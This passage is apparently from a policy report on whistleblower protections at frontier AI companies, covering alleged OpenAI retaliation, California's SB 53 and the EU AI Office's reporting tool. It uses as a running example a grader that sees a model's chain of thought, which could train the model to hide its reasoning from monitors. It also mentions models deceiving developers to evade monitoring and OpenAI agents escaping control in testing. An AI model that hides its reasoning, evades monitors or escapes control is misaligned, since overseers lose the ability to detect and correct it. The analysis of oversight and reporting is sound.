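Some former employees see a pattern. Girish Sastry, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the company "throws around vague explanations" and expects the story to fade. Repeated cases justify closer scrutiny, but a company with many outspoken safety researchers and a strict leak policy would probably have several disputes like these even if it never retaliated. The three unresolved cases therefore don't prove retaliation, even when taken together.

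### Retaliation or enforcement?

Retaliation means harming someone because they made a report, so proving it requires proving why they were harmed. An outsider usually sees only that an employee criticised the company and that the company later dismissed them. The outsider would see the same events if the company had dismissed the employee for breaking a genuine rule.

Confidentiality rules make it especially hard to tell retaliation from fair enforcement. Safety researchers talk to outside evaluators, write proposals with people at other organisations, and handle the incidents a company most wants to keep quiet. Even if OpenAI enforced its rules on outside contact fairly, it would probably dismiss more safety researchers than payroll staff. But a company that wants to remove a critic can also easily find a breach of these rules, particularly if it hasn't written them clearly.

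The best evidence would be how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose twenty employees had messaged outside researchers on an unapproved app, three of them were prominent critics, and the company dismissed exactly those three. If it had picked three of the twenty at random, the chance of this result would be

1 / C(20, 3) = 1 / 1,140.

Chance would then be a poor explanation. The critics might still have sent more sensitive messages than the other seventeen, so an investigator would need to compare what people shared as well as which app they used. In the OpenAI case, the other employees the security team called in are an obvious comparison group. A regulator could ask what the team found in their cases and whether they kept their jobs.

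The timing of the dismissals is less informative than it looks, because dismissing people a month after a leak and a week after examining their phones is what one would expect both from a company enforcing its rules and from one that had been waiting for an excuse. Earlier documents would be more revealing. An August message in which a manager discussed getting rid of Balesni would suggest that the September investigation was a pretext. If the security team had identified a specific breach before it knew whose phone it was looking at, retaliation would be much less likely.

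Written reasons for a dismissal commit a company to one account before it knows how the employee will respond, so others can see if the explanation later changes. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an inbox, and its spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. Without a document, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI changed its account or Wang and the person who dismissed her understood the same conversation differently.

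Both explanations can be partly true. An employee may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked had they been less troublesome. Asking whether OpenAI would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same breach is therefore more useful than asking only whether there was a breach.

### What else deters people

Dismissal is especially expensive for employees paid partly in equity, because their shares stop vesting. Suppose an engineer has a grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years. If the company dismisses them after 18 months, they lose the remaining $2.5 million. Until the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, they may also struggle to sell the $1.5 million that has vested, which could make it harder to pay a lawyer. A damaging disclosure just before a listing could reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of the engineer's friends.

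An employer can also sue for misappropriation of trade secrets. A US law added in 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), provides a partial defence. It gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Its definition of employee includes contractors and consultants, so the immunity could cover an annotator who works under contract.

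An engineer might have logs showing that a grader read the chain of thought, even though the developer told customers that no grader had. The engineer could give the logs in confidence to a state attorney general, as evidence of suspected deception, without liability under trade-secret law. This immunity would not cover giving them to a journalist or to METR, since neither is a government official or a lawyer. It also would not apply if the engineer merely thought the training was unwise. Even where the immunity applies, the company can still sue. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts let a trade-secret claim go ahead against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it couldn't yet tell whether the immunity applied.

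Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements if they want to recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in such a suit. Engineers should therefore be able to find it in their contracts, though few are likely to remember it during a leak investigation.

Foreign staff have more to lose. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A retaliation case usually takes far longer, so the worker might have to leave before winning it.

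Few companies train frontier models, and their staff know one another. A future employer may hear that OpenAI dismissed someone for a "significant breach of trust" but have no way to find out what the breach was. Wang said that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Vague accusations are hard to refute. Greenblatt's move to METR shows that suspicion needn't end a career in AI safety, but METR doesn't build frontier models.

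People may also be unsure what they are allowed to share. Anthropic tried to reduce this uncertainty in October, when it announced that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Under that rule, an Anthropic engineer could presumably tell METR whether a grader had received the chain of thought, unless another exception covers it. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. He says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

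Speaking privately to a sympathetic organisation isn't entirely safe either. Fortune (2025) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who received a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it asked, in effect, for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees. Such a subpoena could reveal an insider's identity even if the group had promised to protect it.

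Some deterrents don't depend on the employer's power, because employees may like their colleagues and believe in their work. One admirer of Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that they had defended OpenAI whenever they thought outside criticism was unfair. People like that may prefer to fix a problem quietly, at least until they conclude that nobody is listening. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Employees who heard about this might reasonably conclude that a warning would achieve nothing.

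Safety-minded employees may also worry that a disclosure will help a competitor or an attacker. After the Astra leak, Pachocki said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. An employee who shared this worry might keep quiet about the technique, but would have much less reason to keep quiet about a faulty grader.

### How common is retaliation?

Estimates of retaliation against whistleblowers in other industries vary widely, mostly because researchers count different people. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. *Blowing the Whistle* (US Merit Systems Protection Board, 2011)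 surveyed federal employees. Of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third perceived threats or acts of reprisal.

The first figure probably overstates the risk of making a report, because it comes from scandals that became public, which would seldom include cases where a manager listened and fixed the problem. The second figure includes many less dramatic cases, but it comes from a workforce with unusually strong job protection. Both rely on what employees believed or alleged, which the employer may dispute, as the OpenAI dismissals show.

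Neither figure is a good estimate for an engineer at a frontier AI company. But the federal survey suggests a pattern that also applies there: a whistleblower's risk is roughly the chance that the employer identifies them multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If only five people know what a particular grader received, the chance of identification is high even for an anonymous report, and the employer may investigate all five. The other four could then suffer for a disclosure they didn't make, which gives them a reason to discourage a colleague from reporting.

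More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter calling for slower development, and Wang guessed that they made up about 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. So fear has not stopped all AI staff from criticising their industry, but signing a warning alongside a thousand colleagues is much safer than disclosing a fact that only five people know. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter rather than been afraid.

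An anonymous survey would be a better measure if an independent body ran it and published the sample and the exact questions. It could ask whether employees know where to report a false statement about training, whether they expect to keep their jobs if they report one, and whether they have withheld a concern in the past year. "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" would be too vague, because an employee could truthfully answer yes while thinking only of arguments on Slack.

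## Reporting under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets some employees of AI companies tell the state about a grave danger even if the danger breaks no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower sections took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026). The act also prohibits certain false statements about safety. That prohibition may be more useful for testing claims about training than the new right to report dangers.

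The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and employee protections in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, found that in January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI qualified as large. The list has probably grown since, as companies train bigger models.

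### Who has protection

Before SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected whistleblowers in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee for telling a government agency about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) lists no amendment after 2023, so this was still the law when SB 53 took effect.

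SB 53 added section 1107.1, which protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The table compares the two sections.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they may report | A violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
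| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Inside recipients | A superior, or any employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or another covered employee with that authority |
| Trade secrets | Employers may still act against employees who breach their confidentiality | No such exception |

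Commentators disagree about how many people SB 53 protects, largely because they are describing different kinds of report. San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the law excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, wrote that all employees now have protection if they report their company's false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute supports Ganz and Koch on violations of the act, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves other employees' right to report them under section 1102.5. The Public Press is right about dangers that break no law, because the act protects only covered employees who report them.

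An accountant who learns that a large developer they work for has lied about its safety testing can tell the Attorney General and is protected under section 1102.5. If the company has told the truth but its testing is dangerously poor, the accountant probably has no protection for reporting it.

It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. The definition depends on four kinds of critical safety incident:

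1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

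LawAI points out that a court could read the definition of "covered employee" broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. It thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered.

The fourth kind of incident matters most to people who work on the chain of thought. An engineer whose job includes keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that monitors can rely on it, is arguably managing the risk that the model will deceive those monitors. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes the definition look narrower than it is, because it lists only the first three kinds, all of which require harm to have happened.

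The statute uses the list of incidents to define who is covered. A covered employee may report a danger before any harm occurs, and any employee may report a violation that never harms anyone. The Public Press made a more serious mistake when it read the list as what employees may report and concluded that most reports are protected only after someone has been hurt.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

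A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the possible harm must be very large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing at least one of three things:

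- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The act excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage, so a developer's lost market value doesn't count towards the $1 billion. This exclusion doesn't prevent an employee from claiming for shares lost through retaliation, because the word "property" appears in these sections only in the definitions of harm. The Public Press, however, took the exclusion to limit what a whistleblower could recover in court.

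The numerical threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, not its probability. A small chance of an accident that kills 200 people might meet the definition if the risk is foreseeable and material. A near-certainty of 49 deaths would not, as LawAI notes, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. LawAI adds that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however large.

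In one respect, the whistleblower sections are broader than the rest of the act. They cover risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and they cover risks that arise during development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the act's disclosure rules for companies, and that OpenAI later asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. An employee who had foreseen a catastrophic attack during training could still have reported the danger, though the company had no duty to report the incident.

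### How sure an employee must be, and whom to tell

SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger or a violation. This is an objective test, so a sincere suspicion isn't enough, but the employee doesn't have to be right. An engineer who reads a log and reasonably concludes that a grader received the chain of thought should keep the protection even if the log later turns out to be mislabelled.

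The anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide has a lower standard. A covered employee may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation. LawAI warns that an employee who reports an honest hunch through the channel and then loses their anonymity has no claim for retaliation under section 1107.1 unless they can show reasonable cause.

Section 1107.1 may also leave some internal reports unprotected because it limits who can receive them. It protects a report to someone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A company might route its anonymous channel to a lawyer who is neither. The employee could argue that an act that creates a channel must also protect the people who use it, but the wording doesn't settle this. Someone reporting a violation could rely on section 1102.5 instead,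 because it protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate.

Outside the company, a covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Attorney General here must be California's, since the act requires the Attorney General to send reports to the state's legislature and governor. Luskin wasn't sure whether the act meant the California or the US Attorney General, but the latter would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", and both Luskin and LawAI leave that open.

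The California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives companies' incident reports, isn't on the list of recipients for reports about dangers. But employees can report violations to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. Neither section mentions journalists or includes outside evaluators such as METR. SB 53 protects only reports to the listed recipients, although Luskin describes it as protecting employees who "warn the public".

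### What the developer must do

Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can either display a permanent notice in the workplace and make sure that new and remote staff receive an equivalent one, or write to each covered employee at least once a year and have them acknowledge the notice. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells employers to notify all employees, which would be a sensible precaution but is more than the statute requires.

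A company that uses written notices has to decide who is covered, and the acknowledgements record its decision. A regulator could ask whether the reinforcement-learning engineers received a notice. If they did, the company would find it hard to argue in a later lawsuit that they weren't covered.

Only large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. A board member of a large developer should therefore be able to learn that an engineer has reported a faulty grader without relying on a leak.

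The act requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the term. LawAI notes that the act doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, and that they may often succeed, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel.

Frontier developers also may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making these reports. The ban would apply to a confidentiality agreement that forbade a safety researcher to tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger, but it wouldn't free the researcher to tell a newspaper. The act also doesn't specifically mention former employees or threats to cancel their vested equity, which made OpenAI's exit agreements effective.

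### If the developer retaliates

Under Section 1107.1, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The developer therefore has to answer the useful question from the previous section, which is whether it would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same breach.

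For example, suppose a safety researcher reports a danger to the Attorney General, and the company dismisses them a month later for using an unapproved messaging app. If the researcher can show that managers discussed the report when deciding on the dismissal, the company would need strong evidence that it dismisses others for using the app. A written policy that it rarely enforced would probably not be enough.

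The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order can't stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

An employee who wins can recover legal fees. As Luskin points out, the act doesn't specify compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay, but Greenberg Traurig says employees may also pursue damages. They may be able to get them under other state laws, because the act's remedies are in addition to those laws' remedies. Section 1102.5 provides for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. LawAI points out that this is too little to deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million, though a lawsuit might.

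SB 53's better-known penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies to large developers that break their own safety framework, make false statements, or fail to publish or report what the act requires. It does not cover retaliation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

### When a grader has seen the chain of thought

Suppose a large developer's published framework says that no automated grader sees the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. An employee then finds a run in which a software error passed the chain of thought to a grader in 8% of episodes, the same share that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.

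The error probably isn't a catastrophic danger by itself. The employee would have to explain how it might lead to a disaster. Perhaps the model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning, the company relies on that reasoning to catch a dangerous agent, and an agent that escaped notice could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each step is possible, but to show a "specific and substantial" danger, the employee would need evidence for most of them, such as test transcripts in which the model concealed an attack. If a model had deceived its monitors outside a test in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, that would be a critical safety incident, and the company would have to report it to OES within 15 days of discovering it.

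The easier argument is that the developer broke the act by failing to follow its own framework. A large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A rule about graders fits naturally under that risk. If the framework states the rule as a commitment, a single run that breaks it appears to violate the act, even if nobody intended it. The act excuses honest and reasonable mistakes in statements, but not failures to comply.

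SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also forbidden to make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances, so whether a false statement violates the act depends partly on what the developer knew.

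For example, the company might publish its framework in March and carry out the faulty run in June, and an engineer might report the fault to a manager in a dated message in July. In September, the company releases the model with a system card repeating that no grader saw the reasoning. The claim was probably honest in March, but by September it was false and someone in authority knew it. Whoever wrote the system card may not have known, but the company would struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish the claim without asking the engineers. The engineer's message could therefore be as valuable to the Attorney General as the grader's logs.

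A false statement must also be material, and no known court decision had addressed what that means for claims about training. An error affecting 8% of episodes seems much more likely to be material than one affecting fewer than 0.01%, especially if the developer cites clean reasoning as a reason to trust its monitoring.

Small changes in the facts can change the answer considerably:

| What the developer published | What the employee found | Likely position under SB 53 |
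|---|---|---|
| A framework stating that no grader sees the reasoning | One accidental exposure | Failure to comply with the framework, if the developer is large |
| A system card repeating this after an internal report | The same exposure | Probably a false statement too, if it is material |
| A framework saying the company "aims to avoid" grading the reasoning | One accidental exposure | Probably no violation, unless the company knew that exposures were routine and the wording misled people |
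| A blog post, but nothing in the framework | One exposure that the company already knew about | Possibly a false statement about managing catastrophic risk |
| Nothing about graders | Deliberate grading of the reasoning | Probably no violation; reportable only as a catastrophic danger |

The last row shows an awkward incentive for developers to promise less. A developer that makes no promise about graders cannot break one, so its employees have less to report. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said of developers that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An auditor should therefore check whether a promise appears in the legally required framework or only in a blog post.

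Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents the act requires. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. An insider could tell the Attorney General which redacted passage concerns the graders, and an investigator could then ask for that passage instead of every training record.

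### Four people who might report it

An engineer who wrote the reward code has first-hand evidence and can report the framework violation or the false statement under section 1102.5, even if they aren't a covered employee. The trade-secret exception is the main complication, because reward code is likely to be confidential. An engineer who is unsure whether they're covered would be safer describing the problem and identifying the relevant training run than copying the code. The federal immunity described earlier can protect the engineer from trade-secret liability, but not from dismissal.

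A safety evaluator employed by the developer is much more likely to be covered, and can report both a violation and a catastrophic danger. They may know less about the graders, but the act doesn't require them to have discovered the facts themselves. If an engineer showed them the log, they could have reasonable cause to report it, and might be better able to explain why it is dangerous.

Whether SB 53 protects contractors is less clear than most commentary suggests. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill described protection for both employees and contractors, but an Assembly analysis of a later version described protection only for employees. LawAI concludes that SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, although someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that they are an employee. Ganz and Koch also think a good lawyer might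 get some contractors covered by the act.

Section 1102.5 may help some of the others. Its definition of "employer" includes client employers, which are broadly businesses that get workers from a labour contractor. An annotator employed by a staffing company might therefore be protected against both that company and the developer when reporting a violation. A freelancer with no employer probably wouldn't have this protection. Outside evaluation organisations are in a similar position. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut the provisions protecting them at the last minute, so a nondisclosure agreement can still stop an evaluator from escalating a concern.

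According to LawAI, California's whistleblower law applies only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, so an employee abroad may have the same logs as a colleague in San Francisco but no protection under it. An engineer in London with an English contract could still give the Attorney General useful information, but should first find out what protection British law offers. Remote work alone doesn't exclude anyone, since the notice rules expressly include covered remote employees.

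### Is the law too narrow?

An earlier, broader version of SB 53 would have let any employee report a "critical risk" or a false statement about how the developer managed one, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would also have protected contractors, advisers and board members.

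Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 53, defended the compromise to the Public Press, saying that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the law unfairly, and that companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a less convincing one against protecting reports to the Attorney General. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of government.

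The high threshold will probably deter some useful reports. An employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the burden in telling the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem could cause enough damage. Still, an engineer who is confident that a grader was given the model's reasoning may have no idea whether that could contribute to more than 50 deaths. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover significant harm to even one person.

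SB 53's lack of protection for talking to the press matters most when the official recipients don't act on a report. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change what they do. If a covered employee made a protected report of a serious danger and the company carried on regardless, the obvious next step would be to go to a newspaper, which SB 53 wouldn't protect.

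Supporters can fairly reply that the act only adds to existing law. Before 2026, a false statement about a safety framework might have broken no California law unless it misled consumers or investors. Such a statement can now be a violation by itself, and any employee may report it. Luskin, who is otherwise critical of the act, notes that California employees may also be able to sue for wrongful discharge, without meeting SB 53's thresholds, if their dismissal violates public policy.

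Courts could widen the protection further through interpretation. The act requires them to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, including transparency, so a judge could reasonably decide that "covered employee" includes engineers whose work affects monitoring. The developer would respond that an earlier version protected every employee and that legislators deliberately narrowed it. That history makes it hard for a court to ignore the limit entirely, but it doesn't show that the limit excludes engineers who manage the relevant risks.

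Ganz and Koch hope that OES will also set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments, so that less depends on individual employees. The statute offers only limited support for this, because it requires OES to create a way for companies to submit summaries of their assessments but doesn't expressly let OES decide what an assessment must contain.

The state will also need staff who understand the reports. In a survey of frontier-company employees by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower organisation's survey may be unusually worried, so the result may not represent the whole workforce. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, who could distinguish between technical evidence such as a grader's log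 and a monitorability score.

### Use of the law by December 2026

As of December 2026, no lawsuit or enforcement action under SB 53's whistleblower sections had been widely reported. Employees may still have used them without it becoming public, because a report to the Attorney General would normally stay confidential and a company might settle a complaint privately.

The best-known allegation that a developer had broken the act came from an outside group, the Midas Project, which in September accused OpenAI of at least three violations. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and that the framework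 explains how its existing safety practices meet regulatory requirements.

The Midas Project noticed from published documents alone that the tiers were missing, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed the models and kept the results private or had never assessed them. An employee who had worked on the models could answer that, and could report it to the Attorney General without having to show that anyone was in danger.

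When Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, it also invited anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents to use the department's online reporting page (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Covered employees can use that page or the state's whistleblower hotline, because the act makes the hotline optional.

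California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November shows why he might want insiders' help. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

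The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. These allegations resemble the violations described in SB 53, though the complaint's title page doesn't cite the law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

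From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregate information about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. The figures need not include violations that other employees report under section 1102.5, or concerns that people raise only inside their companies. A low number could mean that few people were covered, that few knew about the law, or that engineers reported their evidence another way.

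## Reporting to the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. According to A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025), the Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an online inbox for insiders, on 24 November 2025.

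An engineer with something to report under SB 53 may also have something to report to the EU AI Office. OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as both its safety framework under California law and the public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU. A false statement about graders in that document would interest both regulators.

### The whistleblower inbox

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025) adds suppliers. (AIWI is Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, which gave the Office limited advice on the tool's policies.) An annotator at a vendor could therefore use the tool, though SB 53 probably doesn't protect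 most contractors.

People can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists breaches of the duties on general-purpose models among the matters the tool covers. The Office also welcomes information about other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Legal protection is narrower, because it depends on a breach of EU law.

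The European Commission says whistleblowers can follow a report's progress and answer questions through the inbox without giving their names. This is a big advantage over an anonymous letter. If an engineer writes that "a grader saw the reasoning", the Office can ask which training run they mean and whether logs of the grader's inputs still exist.

According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it can't verify how well these safeguards work in practice. Encryption also can't stop an employer from guessing who wrote a report when only a few people could have written it.

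The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it has the authority to handle the case. It should then give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That is slow compared with how quickly AI companies develop new models. OpenAI was already reporting test results for Astra's successor less than three months after it began rolling out Astra.

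Insiders have a formal route to the Office that most outside critics lack. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Office's ordinary complaints tool requires complainants to give their names and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about those duties, but a journalist who suspects that a developer has misdescribed its training can't use either.

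### What changed on 2 August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool protected whistleblowers mainly through confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that insiders who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation. Other EU laws already protected some reports, such as those about product safety or privacy. AIWI argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law, so the protection already applied, but an engineer who relied on that argument would have risked losing their job.

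Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), which prohibits retaliation, has covered reports of AI Act breaches. On the same day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. Before then, the Office could receive a tip about a model but couldn't compel the developer to respond.

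According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office's new powers allow it to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

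### How the Directive protects people who report

A directive requires EU countries to pass laws, so a dismissed engineer would sue under national law. The Directive sets the minimum that this law must provide. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff.

To qualify for protection, people need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and concerned a breach the Directive covers. Reasonable suspicions count, including those about a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to conceal one. As under SB 53, people who make a reasonable mistake keep their protection, but those who knowingly report a falsehood can face penalties.

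People can report to their company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, and the Directive encourages people to use it first if the company can fix the problem and they don't fear retaliation. Article 6 gives people who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

The Directive also protects disclosure to the public, including through the press, in three situations:

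- The person has already reported externally, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would lead to retaliation or had little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

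The first situation partly meets the right-to-warn letter's demand for a fallback when other processes fail. An engineer could report a faulty grader to the AI Office, hear nothing for the whole feedback period, and then go to a newspaper without losing protection. But if the Office had investigated and found no breach, the engineer would struggle to argue that it had failed to act.

In a retaliation case under the Directive, employees have to show only that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. In California, by contrast, the researcher in the earlier example, dismissed for using an unapproved messaging app, would first need evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal.

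Under Article 21, a person who meets the Directive's conditions isn't liable for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could probably send the grader prompt and the relevant log, but would find it hard to justify sending the entire reward code. The Directive doesn't excuse someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the evidence.

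Under Article 24, no contract can waive these rights. OpenAI's old exit agreement would not prevent a former employee in an EU country from reporting a breach of the AI Act today, but it could still stop them from criticising the company over something that broke no EU law.

### When a training practice breaks the rules

The AI Act doesn't prohibit developers from letting a grader read the chain of thought. An insider who reports this practice therefore has to connect it to one of the developer's duties, usually to describe the training accurately or to control the model's risks.

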